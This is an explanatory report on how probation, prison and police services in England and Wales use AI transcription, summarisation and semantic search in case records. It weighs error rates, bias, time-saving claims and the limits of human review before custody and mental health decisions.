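# Using AI for Paperwork in Criminal Justice While Humans Decide on Mental Health and Custody

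## The work being divided between staff and software

Police forces, prisons and probation services keep a written record on every person they hold or supervise. Staff read these records when deciding whether, where and how strictly to hold or supervise someone, including decisions on bail, security level, release and recall to prison. Some of these agencies now use AI systems to transcribe interviews, summarise files and draft reports. They usually say that people will still assess prisoners' mental health and make custody decisions. England and Wales have the largest documented deployment. Every probation officer there now has Justice Transcribe, software that records and transcribes their conversations with the people they supervise, according to the Ministry of Justice's June 2026 press release, *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims*.

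### One record, from arrest to release

Suppose police in an English town arrest a man for burglary. At the station a custody officer, usually a sergeant with no part in the investigation, opens a custody record and decides whether there are grounds to detain him. The officer asks about illness, medication and past self-harm, records the answers, sets how often staff must check on him, and can call a nurse or doctor. After a charge, the custody officer decides whether to bail him or keep him for court. If he stays in custody, an escort record goes with him. It contains warnings about his health and any risk of violence or self-harm, and may be the only information reception staff at the prison have about him when he arrives.

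A magistrate or judge decides on remand and sentence, and may ask a probation officer for a pre-sentence report. Probation is supervision in the community, by court order or after release from prison, with enforceable conditions. To prepare the report, the officer interviews the defendant and reads the prosecution papers and any earlier probation file. The officer then describes the offence, the defendant's circumstances and the risks the defendant poses, and proposes a sentence, which the court need not follow.

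A nurse screens a new prisoner when he arrives. If the screening raises concerns, a clinician carries out a mental health assessment, which is a trained person's judgement of his mental state, needs and risk of suicide or self-harm. Wing officers cannot freely open the health record, so they depend on what clinicians choose to share. The officers write case notes, the entries staff make in a person's official record after a meeting or event, such as a quarrel over the telephone, a refused meal or a good month in the workshop. They can open a care plan if they think he may harm himself, and they can charge him with breaking prison rules. Managers, who may know him mainly through his file, decide his security category.

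Two computer systems hold much of what prison and probation staff write about an offender. GovNet's *The Future of Probation IT* explains that both services use OASys, the system for assessing risks and needs, while National Delius is probation's own system of record. Staff add more than 40 million contact logs a year to Delius, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Helping probation practitioners spend less time searching and more time supporting people* (2026). Officers often take over cases from one another and have to work out a stranger's history from colleagues' entries. They search the logs to prepare for meetings and inform risk assessments, a use that the Ministry of Justice's *nDelius Contact Log Semantic Search* lists among the purposes of its search tool.

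How a prisoner is released depends on the sentence. For most prisoners on fixed terms, the law sets the point of release and staff work out the date from court documents, without anyone judging whether the prisoner is ready. Clerical work alone can therefore change how long someone stays in custody. The Ministry of Justice's *Digital overhaul of prison system to drive down release errors* promised up to £82 million in April 2026, after an independent review of mistaken releases, and attributed part of the problem to outdated paper systems. The UK government has since added software that extracts key information from emailed court warrants so that the information reaches the right prison.

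The Parole Board decides on release for people serving life and other indeterminate sentences, and for some on fixed terms. Its members read a dossier of reports by prison staff, probation officers and often psychologists, may hold a hearing, and give written reasons for their decision. Our burglar would probably not come before the Board at first. He leaves prison on licence, supervised by a probation officer who writes a note after each meeting. If he breaks the licence conditions, the officer can start his recall to prison, and a panel of the Board may then read those notes.

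### What each kind of software adds to the record

Speech recognition turns recorded speech into a transcript, which is meant to be word for word and ideally adds nothing the speakers did not say. Errors can still be serious, since one wrong letter can turn "I'm not taking my tablets" into "I'm now taking my tablets".

A language model is an AI system that produces text by predicting likely continuations of the text before it. Agencies use such models for summarisation, which means shortening or restructuring a text. This requires selecting what matters, and the software makes the first selection. It may omit something relevant or fabricate a statement that nothing in the source supports, often called a hallucination. Thorne recounts in *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* how West Midlands Police relied on output from Microsoft's Copilot about disorder at a football match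 that had never taken place. Fabrications in a case note are likely to be smaller and harder to spot, since the surrounding sentences will be true.

Semantic search finds passages close in meaning to a query even when the words differ, so a search for "smoking" also finds entries that mention "cigarettes". It adds nothing to the record, but its ranking affects which entries a busy officer reads.

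A risk score is a number or band, computed from recorded facts, that estimates the chance of a future event such as reoffending or self-harm. Developers take past cases whose outcomes they know, work out which recorded facts went with the outcome, and give each fact a weight. Staff then enter the facts about a new person. In a common design the software adds up the weights to a sum *s* and converts it into a probability:

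p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

In a made-up example, a man whose weighted facts sum to −1 gets a probability of about 27%. One more recorded fact with a weight of 0.5, such as a missed appointment, raises it to about 38%. This score is a new statement about him that nobody made in an interview, and it depends on both the weights and what somebody wrote down.

These differences matter because the word "AI" is used for all of these tools. *Artificial Intelligence in Probation* (McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the probation inspectorate, separates semantic search, statistical prediction and generative systems such as language models because their capabilities and risks differ. It does not count OASys as AI, since OASys is a structured assessment with statistical scoring inside it. Since 2019, prisons have had a tool that estimates how many violent incidents a prisoner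 may be involved in over the next year. The Ministry of Justice's *AI Action Plan Explorer* presents this tool alongside the ministry's transcription software.

### The proposed division of labour

In *AI behind the walls*, published by Corrections1 in 2026 for American correctional staff, Eliasar Herrera describes AI as an assistant. Herrera oversees contracts at the US Federal Bureau of Prisons but writes in a personal capacity. He says AI may help case managers compile case notes, organise reports, find missing information and suggest programmes for a prisoner. He argues that it should not make the final decision on custody, discipline, use of force, classification or release planning, and that a trained professional must answer any question it raises.

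If "final" is taken literally, software could propose a security level as long as an officer made the last choice. Herrera is sometimes stricter than that. When software has suggested programmes, he still wants the case manager to make the recommendation. He does not list mental health assessment among the reserved matters, although it is hard to believe he would leave it to software.

British ministers mainly argue that AI would save staff time. David Lammy, the justice secretary, told the Law Gazette that less administration would free staff for "the things only humans can do", meaning monitoring offenders and protecting the public. The Ministry of Justice's *AI Action Plan for Justice* states that AI should "support, not substitute, human judgment", in a passage about the independence of judges, prosecutors and oversight bodies. Sir Brian Leveson's review of the criminal courts took the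 same position in February 2026. Legal Cheek's *Use AI to help tackle huge court backlog, says top retired judge* (2026) reports that he would use AI "solely to augment rather than replace human decision-making" and that he warned against predictive tools in particular. The Council of Europe's 2024 recommendation, which covers prison and probation services, also says that AI should assist staff, not replace them.

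The ministry's plans for AI go beyond clerical help. According to the Ministry of Justice's July 2025 release *AI to stop prison violence before it happens*, the same action plan uses AI to predict the risk a prisoner poses and to inform decisions to put dangerous prisoners under tighter supervision. Phil Brown, an AI fellow at the ministry, accepts that AI can increasingly take on parts of professional judgement, but argues in *What Does a Human-Centric Approach to AI Mean* that people must remain responsible for decisions and their consequences. This is a narrower claim than Lammy's, because a person can be responsible for a decision even when software has done much of the analysis behind it.

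Organisations also divide the work in different ways. CJTEC's *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Corrections*, an older brief from an American research consortium, divides the work of jails, prisons and community supervision into decisions and tasks. It classes granting parole as a decision, but completing risk and needs assessments and predicting a prisoner's risk from past records as tasks, although many practitioners would call both of these judgement. New Zealand's corrections department instead divides the work by how sensitive the information is. The Otago Daily Times' *Corrections labels staff's AI use as 'unacceptable'* reported that the department's staff may not use Copilot to draft, structure or analyse any report that contains personal information, and that some had done so anyway.

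Agencies that allow AI into the record use human review as the safeguard. A person checks the output before anyone uses it and can change or reject it. The known weakness of this review is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny or to miss what the machine doesn't flag.

### Staffing and caseload

At the end of June 2026, the Probation Service in England and Wales had 5,445 full-time equivalent probation officers against a target of 7,380, a shortfall of 1,935 (HM Prison and Probation Service, 2026). In March 2025 the shortfall was 1,479. It grew over the spring of 2026 mainly because the target rose, though the number of officers also fell by 109 in three months. Recruitment has gone better for probation services officers, a less qualified grade that includes people training to become probation officers. Their number grew by 13.6% in a year to 5,924.

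The government listed "rising caseloads" among the pressures on the probation service in a statement to the House of Lords (UK Parliament, *Update on Probation Delivery*, 2026), but the totals show less of a rise than this suggests. The Ministry of Justice's *Offender management* figures show 239,041 people on the probation caseload in June 2010, a peak of about 265,000 in 2017 and 241,119 in June 2026, though a change of method in January 2026 makes the latest figure hard to compare. The mix of cases has changed more. The National Audit Office's *Building an effective and resilient Probation Service* (2025) found that the share of higher-risk cases, which only qualified officers may handle, rose from 12% in June 2021 to 22% in December 2024.

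The quality of judgement has suffered too. In 2024, inspectors found that practitioners had adequately assessed the risk of harm in 28% of the cases inspected, compared with 60% in 2018–19, though the National Audit Office cautions that inspection methods changed between the two periods. Managers attributed much of the poor performance to a shortage of qualified staff and too little experience among the rest.

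The ministry estimates that its transcription tool will save about 450,000 hours a year, according to the National Audit Office's *AI transcription tool used by probation officers highlights opportunities*. If a full-time officer works some 1,600 hours a year, the saving equals about 280 posts, or a seventh of the shortfall, assuming every saved hour goes into useful work. The tool could still be worth having, but less typing does not make an inexperienced officer better at judging danger.

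McClory-Tiarks and colleagues doubt that AI will always save time. Taking notes by hand may be part of how an officer engages with the person they are talking to. Checking AI output also takes time, and the extra work can fall to other people. When Hertfordshire police tried language models for witness statements, the officers taking the statements had less to write, but disclosure staff and prosecutors had more work because they had to disclose every version.

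Prisons have few staff to spare. They had 22,001 officers in June 2026, 3.1% fewer than a year before, and three in ten had less than three years' service. The Ministry of Justice's *Offender management statistics quarterly* reports that the prison population was about 1,500 lower than in June 2025, after changes to recall rules. Some of the work is moving to probation. The National's *UK government early prisoner release scheme boosted by AI* (2026) reports that the Sentencing Act 2026 increases the use of community sentences and that some 4,500 prisoners are due to leave early under a scheme that began in October.

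The National also credits the transcription tool with speeding up probation decisions in that scheme. The audit office's own announcement describes quicker and better notes, and officers who pay more attention to the person in front of them, but it doesn't claim that decisions are faster. The mistake is easy to make because people in this work base their decisions on the notes.

### The record as evidence

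Small changes of wording can matter. Herrera warns that if a rough note has a resident saying he was late because of work, AI should not turn this into a statement that the resident "admitted violating the schedule". Suppose it does, and the officer, with six more people to see that day, approves the text. Some months later a colleague takes over the case and finds an admitted breach on file. She marks his compliance as poor, the risk score goes up, and a manager considering a recall reads her assessment. People made all of these decisions, perhaps conscientiously, but only the first officer heard what the man said.

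Officers have always paraphrased, and a tired officer can write the same unfair sentence without software. AI drafts should therefore be compared with the notes such officers write now, which are incomplete. But the mistake arises differently when software writes the draft. Choosing the words may remind an officer that the man explained himself and admitted nothing, whereas an officer who only approves the note has to notice that a fluent sentence in the draft is wrong.

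Critics in Canada have raised the same worry about a trial of AI to help staff prepare the criminal profile reports required when a prisoner enters the federal system. The trial used anonymised or synthetic data, and the prison service had not put the software into operational use. Howard Sapers of the Canadian Civil Liberties Association still warned that such systems could copy outdated or incorrect records and so affect parole and classification (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026, *Canada testing AI to profile federal inmates, raising bias and rights concerns*). Jennifer Evans, an AI analyst, added that such errors are hard to detect and that they spread.

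For both Herrera and the British ministry, the safeguard is that a person makes the decision and answers for it. But that person judges from a file, and software may have chosen some of its words, left others out or supplied a number. It is therefore an open question whether having a person decide is enough to keep the judgement human, and the answer depends on what happens to the record before the decision-maker opens it.

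## Turning a recorded interview into a case note

Probation officers in England and Wales used to take notes by hand during conversations, then type them up between appointments. With Justice Transcribe, they record the conversation and get a transcript and a draft note. The Ministry of Justice and HM Prison and Probation Service tested the tool in 2025. In October of that year, they planned to equip a thousand officers, as So (2025) reported in *UK justice ministry to implement AI-powered transcription tool for offender conversations*. They rolled it out to all officers in February and March 2026, according to the National Audit Office.

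The Ministry of Justice reports that more than 12,000 probation officers had the tool by mid-September. That is more than twice the number of fully qualified officers, so the figure must include probation services officers. The ministry is also considering using the tool in prisons and courts and with the police.

### From the meeting to the file

Before recording, the officer should tell the person that software will turn the conversation into a record, and give them a chance to object. Someone on licence may not feel free to do so, because the officer can start their recall to prison. Social workers have a similar difficulty with children. Oliver Bruff, a researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent body that studies how AI affects society, discussed this in CELCIS's webinar on children's care, *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* He said some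 children disliked having the device in the room because they had bad memories of police interviews. Some social workers said they would not use the tools with adults who had paranoia or schizophrenia, because the recording would distress them, and probation officers also supervise people with these illnesses.

The microphone picks up what people say and little else. If an officer asks a man whether he has thought about suicide, and he shrugs and looks at the floor, the recording contains only the question and a silence, so the officer has to add the shrug to the note herself. Noise and people talking over each other also make a recording harder to transcribe. Ministry of Justice analysts faced this problem when they compared AI models with human translators on foreign-language recordings. Their report, *Using AI to analyse foreign language audio* (2026), lists slang, overlapping speech and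 poor sound as things mainstream tools can't always handle. A probation interview in English can contain all three.

Speech recognition software cuts the sound into slices a fraction of a second long, and a model works out which words most probably produced them. The model uses the surrounding words as well as the sound, which lets it choose between "their" and "there" but also means it often turns a mumbled phrase into good English that the speaker may not have said.

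The software also has to work out who said what, a step called diarisation. In a common design, it measures features of the voice in each short stretch of speech, groups the stretches that sound alike, and labels each group as one speaker. Short answers give it little to measure, and when two people talk at once it may label them as one speaker. Interviews about risk are full of short answers and interruptions. If the officer asks "so you'd been drinking" and the software attributes the line to the man, her question will look like his admission in the transcript.

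A language model drafts the note from the transcript and a set of instructions. Justice Transcribe organizes the note under headings, which for a supervision meeting might be housing, work, alcohol and drugs, relationships and risk. Headings help a colleague find something quickly a year later, but they can also lead the model to write something under each one, even if the interview didn't cover it. If nobody mentioned self-harm, the note should record that under the relevant heading. But because the model predicts likely text, it may write the kind of sentence that usually appears there.

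The officer then reads the draft, corrects it, adds anything the recording missed and approves it. Dumfries and Galloway, a Scottish council, uses a commercial tool called Magic Notes in its social work. Stephen Morgan, who runs the service, told the CELCIS webinar that staff must edit every note and take responsibility for it before copying it into the council's case system. First-line managers also check that notes are personal to the family and don't look as though AI wrote them, but that check would not catch a false statement that was specific to the family and sounded natural.

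After the officer files the note, it joins the contact log that colleagues search and quote. Bruff's team wants decision-makers to be able to tell when AI helped to write a record. It also wants public bodies to enter these tools in the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, the UK government's public register of algorithms. An entry normally explains how a tool works and how its owner tested it. The entry for Justice Transcribe was still in progress in September 2026, nearly a year after the ministry began counting the meetings the tool summarised.

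Officers in some courts are piloting the same approach for pre-sentence report interviews. The software drafts structured notes, which the officer reviews and uses as one of several sources for the report. An error in the notes could affect the defendant's sentence.

### Counting wrong words

Engineers usually judge speech recognition by its word error rate. Someone types out exactly what the speakers said, and a program lines this up with the software's transcript and counts the wrong words (substitutions), the missing words (deletions) and the extra words (insertions):

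word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

A transcript's word error rate doesn't measure how much the errors change its meaning. Suppose a man says "I'm not thinking of hurting myself" in a 700-word interview, and the software drops the "not" but gets everything else right. The error rate is 0.14%, which is excellent by the usual standard, but in the transcript he tells his officer that he is thinking of hurting himself. A transcript that only left out fifty "ums" would have an error rate of 7.1%, fifty times higher, without misleading anyone.

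If the man instead says that he is thinking of hurting himself and the software inserts a "not", the error rate is again 0.14%, but a colleague who reads the transcript will be falsely reassured. Anyone testing a tool for probation would therefore want a separate count of errors in negatives, names, dates, drugs and amounts. They would also need to count speech attributed to the wrong person, because a transcript can have every word right and still attribute the officer's words to the man.

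Even a low error rate leaves many errors in the transcript of a long meeting. People speaking at an ordinary pace say about 4,500 words in half an hour. If the software gets 5% of them wrong, an illustrative rate, the transcript has 225 errors. Most will be trivial, which makes the serious ones harder to find.

An average error rate can hide large differences between speakers. Suppose a tool gets 3% of words wrong for nine people in ten and 15% for the tenth. Its average is 4.2%, which looks acceptable for everyone. Bruff said academic research had found that transcription tools can do worse with some accents, with people whose first language isn't English and with people who have speech impediments. Harrington (2024), in *Towards improving transcripts of audio recordings in the criminal justice system*, studied how regional accents and background noise affect transcripts of recorded evidence.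 She was concerned that juries rely on such transcripts to understand poor recordings. A colleague reading a case note will usually have no recording to listen to, and so relies on the note even more.

The public figures needed to settle this for the current tools are missing. The February, June and August editions of the Ministry of Justice's *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026) have no word error rate, either overall or by accent. Councils also lack detailed information on how different tools compare for accuracy or bias, according to *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026), an article by an associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute. A few months earlier, Parker's *Transcribing trust* (2025) credited newer AI models with much more accurate speech recognition than their predecessors. Average accuracy has probably improved a great deal, but a probation officer in Bradford still can't look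 up how accurately her tool transcribes speech like that of the man she is interviewing.

New Law Journal's *AI transcripts put to the test* (2026) reported that in April 2026 ministers commissioned research into whether Justice Transcribe could transcribe Crown Court hearings to the required standard. Every probation officer already had the tool by then. The Ministry of Justice hopes it will make court transcripts cheaper and quicker to produce. Courts need exact words, so a tool could fail their test and still be good enough for case notes. The research could still produce the sort of error rates that probation lacks, if it reports them for different kinds of speaker and the ministry publishes them.

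Software can also add whole sentences to a transcript. NYU warns its researchers that transcription tools have inserted text nobody spoke, attributed speech to the wrong person and got full sentences wrong. It refers them to *Careless Whisper* (2024), in which Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, and found invented phrases or sentences in the transcripts of about 1% of audio clips. These were more common when recordings had long pauses, as they do when the speaker has aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The result is now old because the team tested a 2023 version of one model. But people also pause when they are upset or deciding whether to say something, so the test would be worth repeating on the tools that probation and prison staff use now.

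### What can go wrong in the summary

A summary can mislead even when the transcript is perfect. Word error rate can't measure a summary's accuracy, because any summary leaves out most of the words.

Suppose a man on licence tells his officer, "My brother's drinking again, so I've been stopping at my mum's. I missed Tuesday because the buses were off. I rang, but nobody picked up." If the draft note says he missed Tuesday's appointment but leaves out the phone call, that is an omission, even though every sentence in the note is true. If it says he is drinking again, it attributes his brother's behaviour to him. If it adds that he agreed to see an alcohol worker, that is a fabrication. If it says he "claimed" the buses weren't running, it changes the tone by implying that his explanation was a lie.

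An officer who was in the room would probably catch the invented alcohol worker. She would find it harder to notice the missing phone call, because nothing in the note would remind her of it. That omission matters more than it seems, since a man who rang to explain his absence looks very different from one who didn't turn up and never called.

Social workers have seen several of these errors in practice. The Ada Lovelace Institute published its report, also called *Scribe and Prejudice?*, in February 2026 as part of a project described in its *Transcribing trust*. The research covered 17 local authorities in England and Scotland from spring to autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), a community interest company. Some press accounts say the team interviewed 39 social workers, but Bruff, who worked on the study, counts 39 interviews in total. Most were with social workers, and the rest were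 with senior managers and with experts from industry and universities. Interviews like these can show what kinds of error occur, but not how common they are.

In the worst case, a social worker used a tool to summarise a conversation, and the summary "indicated that there was suicidal ideation". The worker told the researchers that the client had not talked about suicidal thoughts at any point, according to Social Work Today's *‘Biased outputs’ and ‘hallucinations’* (2026). Bruff adds that the worker noticed the passage and removed it before the note went into the local authority's system. The evidence is one worker's account of one meeting, with no recording for outsiders to check, though it is hard to see why someone who used the tool willingly would make it up.

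Other interviewees had found misspelt names or the wrong people's names. One document dwelt on things like the weather or someone's pets, when the social worker wanted a record of the fierce arguments a child's parents were having at home. Another social worker called the language her tool used about children "horrific" and said she spent a lot of time correcting it. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* says the report has "many resonances with probation".

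Bias in summaries is harder for an individual officer to see. Social Work Today describes a study in which researchers had AI models summarise long-term care records from an English local authority. Some models consistently played down women's health problems and needs compared with men's, and used words such as "disabled" and "complex" much more often for men. An officer approving one note at a time can't see this pattern, because each summary might look reasonable on its own and the bias only appears when someone compares many of them. In probation, a similar pattern could mean that women's needs get less attention in their files, although Justice Transcribe may not share those models' faults.

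In an independent evaluation of AI documentation tools in acute NHS services, 37.3% of logged uses needed editing for clinical accuracy, and 44.4% of participating clinicians found invented information at least once. Probation meetings differ too much from hospital ones for these percentages to apply directly, but they make it hard to dismiss the social workers' accounts as isolated cases.

People who run these tools and people who study them disagree about what the software does. At the CELCIS webinar, Morgan compared Magic Notes to "a Dictaphone and a typist", though he admitted the comparison was clumsy. He said his council isn't collecting new kinds of data or asking the tool to analyse anything, so only the way staff get their notes typed has changed. In Durham University's *Ambient scribes as narrative technologies*, Ostherr, Engebretsen and Woods argue that AI scribes, the medical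 version of these tools, work more like another clinician in the room than like a stenographer, because they make selections and bring in assumptions.

Morgan's comparison to a typist fits the transcript well, but not the summary or the list of agreed actions that Magic Notes produces after a meeting, because a typist doesn't choose which parts of a dictation to type. Some of the social workers in the Ada Lovelace study used their tools only to transcribe. A probation service could do the same and leave officers to decide what matters. It would lose much of the benefit, though, because an officer with ten appointments has no time to read ten long transcripts, and neither does a colleague who takes over the case.

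Parker accepts that AI notes may be as good as those of an overworked social worker, or better. This would not be hard to test. Officers could record a set of meetings, write up half in the usual way and half with the tool, and have someone check all the notes against the recordings, counting omissions and false statements.

### How much time the tool saves

Ministers have justified Justice Transcribe mainly by the time it saves. The ministry has a reliable count of the meetings that the tool summarises, but it assumes that the tool saves ten minutes per meeting.

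| Counted up to | Meetings summarised since 7 October 2025 | Hours saved if each meeting saves ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 12 February 2026 | over 150,000 | 25,000 |
| 2 June 2026 | over 800,000 | about 133,000 |
| 29 July 2026 | over 1.2 million | 200,000 |
| 14 September 2026 | over 1.5 million | 250,000 |

The Ministry of Justice published the hours in the first three rows. The hours in the last row come from applying the same ten-minute assumption to its latest count. In the August edition of the data, the ministry calls the ten minutes a "broad operational assumption" and the total "an illustrative estimate only". It warns that the calculation does not account for the length or type of meetings, how officers use the tool or how good the summaries are.

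These warnings are often left out. In the Justice AI Unit's *Building a faster, fairer, and more accessible system with AI*, David Lammy says that trials of the tool saved 25,000 hours, presenting the figure as if it had been measured. The ministry later told Parliament that 800,000 meetings represented around 130,000 hours saved, according to Solicitor News' *Justice transcribes data records over 1 million probation meetings, summarised*, but it did mention the assumption that time.

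The larger figure of 450,000 hours a year is a forecast. The Ministry of Justice bases it on assumptions about how many officers will use the tool, how many meetings they hold and how much time they save per meeting. The ministry sometimes converts the hours to 18,750 calendar days by dividing by 24. Since officers don't work round the clock, a more useful conversion would be about 60,000 working days of seven and a half hours.

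If the tool saves ten minutes a meeting, officers would have to use it in 2.7 million meetings a year to meet the ministry's forecast of hours saved. Between early June and mid-September 2026 they used it for about 47,000 meetings a week, a rate of nearly 2.5 million a year, which would save about 410,000 hours at ten minutes each. The ministry's forecast of use looks reasonable, if slightly high. But the hours saved depend almost entirely on the ten-minute figure, and the annual total falls to about 205,000 if the true saving is five minutes.

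Spread across 12,000 people, 47,000 meetings a week is about four each. At ten minutes saved per meeting, each officer would save about 40 minutes a week, which would be welcome but far from transforming the job. Officers can have ten appointments in a day, so many probably use the tool for only some of their meetings, or seldom use it.

The Ministry of Justice's *Speech AI* also reports a 75% reduction in note-taking time from pilots in Kent, Surrey, Sussex and Wales. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues cite a reported reduction of 50% for the later period up to June 2026. Both percentages could be consistent with the ten-minute saving, which would be half of a 20-minute note or three-quarters of one that takes just over 13 minutes. But *Speech AI* doesn't report how many officers took part, whether anyone timed them or whether the note-taking time included correcting the draft.

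It does quote one officer in the pilot who had ten appointments in a day and, for the first time, finished all the notes before leaving. The officer left at eight in the evening. The tool evidently helped by clearing work that would have taken up the next morning, but the day was still far too long.

Checking can take up much of the time saved. Some social workers in the Ada Lovelace study went through every line and saved no time. Others spent two minutes looking for glaring errors before pasting the note into the system. Estimates of time saved ranged from half of all time spent on documents to an occasional two or three minutes. A service that reports a large average saving may therefore have many staff who check very little. If managers set workloads based on that average, careful officers will fall behind.

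Morgan says staff in the Dumfries and Galloway pilot saved up to nine hours a week on average. He picked a team with many vacancies, which presumably had more to gain than most. The council then trained 1,100 staff and let them choose whether to use the tool, and 300 became regular users. The tool probably suits these people best, so making the other 800 use it might save much less time per person. Once the council has used the tool for a year, Morgan plans to repeat an earlier study of how staff spend their working time. That would be better evidence than staff's own estimates of the time saved.

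Researchers have studied AI note-taking further in medicine. A London study of 16,470 patient encounters at nine sites found that clinicians using it spent 23.5% more time on direct care, while appointments became 8.2% shorter. In a Dutch study, general practitioners saved 42.7 seconds of documentation time per consultation. The most reliable evidence comes from randomised trials, which assign the tool by chance so that enthusiasts don't all end up in one group. In one such trial, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Lukac and colleagues assigned 238 doctors at UCLA Health in California to one of two AI scribes or to their usual way of working. One scribe cut the time doctors spent on each note by about a tenth compared with the control group, while the other made no clear difference.

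These studies don't disprove the ministry's ten-minute saving. GPs' notes are short, and a note that takes four minutes can't be cut by ten. A probation officer has more to write, and more of it in full sentences. But the savings in these studies are much smaller than 50% or 75%, and two products that do the same job gave different results. The ministry could have run a similar trial during the rollout by giving the tool to some offices a few months before others and comparing the time their officers spent on notes. That is harder now that every officer has the tool, but the ministry could still run a trial in prisons or with the police.

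The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, published a case study of Justice Transcribe in October 2026. The office's *Productivity improvement* presents the tool as a practical example for other public bodies, with advice on involving frontline staff and learning from pilots. The office's press release relies on benefits that staff reported and on the ministry's own forecast of hours saved, so the auditors' interest in the tool does not confirm either.

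Staff clearly like the tool. By June 2026 they had left more than 63,000 ratings in the app, averaging 4.7 out of 5, though the ministry warns that these were voluntary and may not represent all users. Social workers told Bruff that they could work roughly normal hours for the first time in years, and several of the benefits he heard about concerned family life and stress more than productivity. If the tool helps the probation service keep its officers, that may matter more than the time it saves, because the service is so short of them.

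How the saved time is used depends on managers. Parker found that social workers mostly decided this for themselves, although one team leader thought that could change, for example through higher caseloads or quicker appointments. Morgan said that some other areas had already treated the freed time as room for more cases. If probation did this, officers would have less time to check each note, and the tool's errors would matter more.

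### Taking notes and building a relationship

The government's independent review of sentencing recommended AI note-taking partly so that officers could spend more time building relationships. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues object that taking notes by hand may itself build the relationship. They cite no measurements, but the objection is plausible. Writing slows the conversation down. The officer asks the man she is interviewing to repeat something, and he can tell from when she writes which of his remarks she thinks important. If she reads a sentence back to him, he can correct it immediately. When the note is made from a recording, most of this happens after he has gone home.

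Officers who use Justice Transcribe mostly report the opposite. One probation services officer quoted by the Justice AI Unit finally has time "to actually look at the person in front of me". That quotation comes from a page promoting the unit's work, but the social workers in the Ada Lovelace interviews, who had no product to promote, also felt more present in meetings when they were not looking at a laptop. Morgan's staff said that stopping to write things down used to take up 30% to 40% of some complex meetings, which suggests that slowing the conversation can also get in the way.

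All of these people are staff. Meers, Leishman and Salter (2026), in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, ran an experiment on carers in England instead. Each carer read a randomly assigned version of a description of a social care assessment. In one version, the social worker took notes by hand. In another, an AI tool took the notes and the social worker checked the summary. In a third, the AI tool took the notes and the description didn't mention a check.

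Meers told the CELCIS webinar that the version without a check scored far worse on almost everything. When the social worker did check, carers rated the AI version above handwritten notes for transparency and for whether the person could give enough information for a fair decision. They rated it lower for privacy, and for whether the social worker treated the person as a person and "not just a case". This last result gives the objection some support, but the carers were judging a story about someone else. A carer asking a council for help is also in a very different position from a man whose officer can send him back to prison.

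The evidence suggests that most officers pay better attention when software takes the notes, but that the people they interview may not experience this as positively as the officers do. Asking people on probation directly would provide better evidence of their experience than either the testimonials or the experiment.

Writing a note also makes an officer decide what the meeting was about, whether the man's story has changed since last month and what to ask him next time. A draft produced by software already contains a first attempt at those decisions, so an inexperienced officer who starts from one may never get much practice at making them. Officers could keep some of the benefits of writing notes themselves by summing up aloud before they stop the recording. The man would hear what his officer intends to write about him, and any objection he made would be in the transcript.

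## Searching files and drafting reports

nDelius, the probation case system, receives an average of roughly 166 entries a year for each person on probation. An officer who takes over a case after three years may therefore inherit some 500 entries, and she seldom has time to read them all. Software can help her search the file or draft a report from it, and both uses affect which parts of the record she sees.

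### How the nDelius search works

The older search in nDelius looked for the exact words an officer typed, plus any synonyms and acronyms in a dictionary that staff maintained by hand. Someone checking for a drinking problem might have had to try "alcohol", "drunk" and "lager". The Ministry of Justice added semantic search because the people who write notes and the people who search them often use different words for the same thing. By March 2025, about 1,000 people used it each day and ran some 5,000 searches each weekday.

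When an officer saves a note, the system copies it to a separate search index. The Ministry of Justice's *Person Search Index From Delius* explains that this index stores each note both as keywords and as a vector, a list of numbers representing the note's meaning. The vector's 1,024 numbers come from a language model that the company Mixedbread AI trained to give similar vectors to passages with similar meanings. When an officer searches a person's log, the same model turns the search into a vector, and the software scores how close it is to each note's vector.

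In its tests of the tool, the ministry measured closeness by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors *a* and *b*:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The software calculates the top of the fraction by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the results. The bottom is the length of one vector times the length of the other. Suppose each vector had only two numbers. If the search "drinking" became (4, 3) and the note "smelt of lager" became (3, 4), their similarity would be (12 + 12) / (5 × 5), or 0.96. A note about a bus pass, at (−3, 4), would score (−12 + 12) / (5 × 5), or 0. The highest possible score is 1, which means both vectors point the same way.

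The search tool in nDelius returns every note that scores above a threshold set by the ministry, whereas many search tools show a fixed number of top results. It also returns the notes that contain the exact words the officer typed. The officer can sort the list by relevance or date and open any note in full.

### What a search can miss

If the threshold is too high, the search leaves out relevant notes. If it is too low, the officer has to pick them out from many irrelevant ones. Engineers measure the two problems separately. Precision is the share of returned notes that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant notes that the search returned. The ministry's main test score, F1, combines them:

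F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a man's log has ten notes about threats to his former partner. A search returns twelve notes, of which eight are relevant. Precision is 67%, recall is 80% and F1 is about 0.73. F1 treats every note as equally important, so it would be the same whether the two missing notes repeated old information or one of them was the only record that he had learned her new address.

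Probation practitioners helped the ministry test the tool by labelling notes for five search terms: accommodation, domestic abuse, police, safeguarding, and alcohol and drugs. None of these is about self-harm or mental health. The ministry found that combining keyword and semantic search worked best and that accuracy varied by term, but it published no scores. When it released these details in October 2025, no outside body had tested the tool.

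Some notes are hard to find because their meaning depends on something outside the text. "Usual bad time around the anniversary" could be the most important entry in a man's file if he tried to kill himself on that date, but a model comparing meanings can't connect it with a search for "suicide". The search also covers only one person's log at a time, so if the man's brother is on probation too and told his own officer about a threat the man had made, a search of the man's log won't return that entry.

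Even with these gaps, the new search is no worse than the old one, because it still returns every literal match and officers can still read the log by hand. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about police searching video for a person on a bicycle. The software may miss some frames, but if nobody could have watched all the footage in time, finding any frames that show the person is an improvement.

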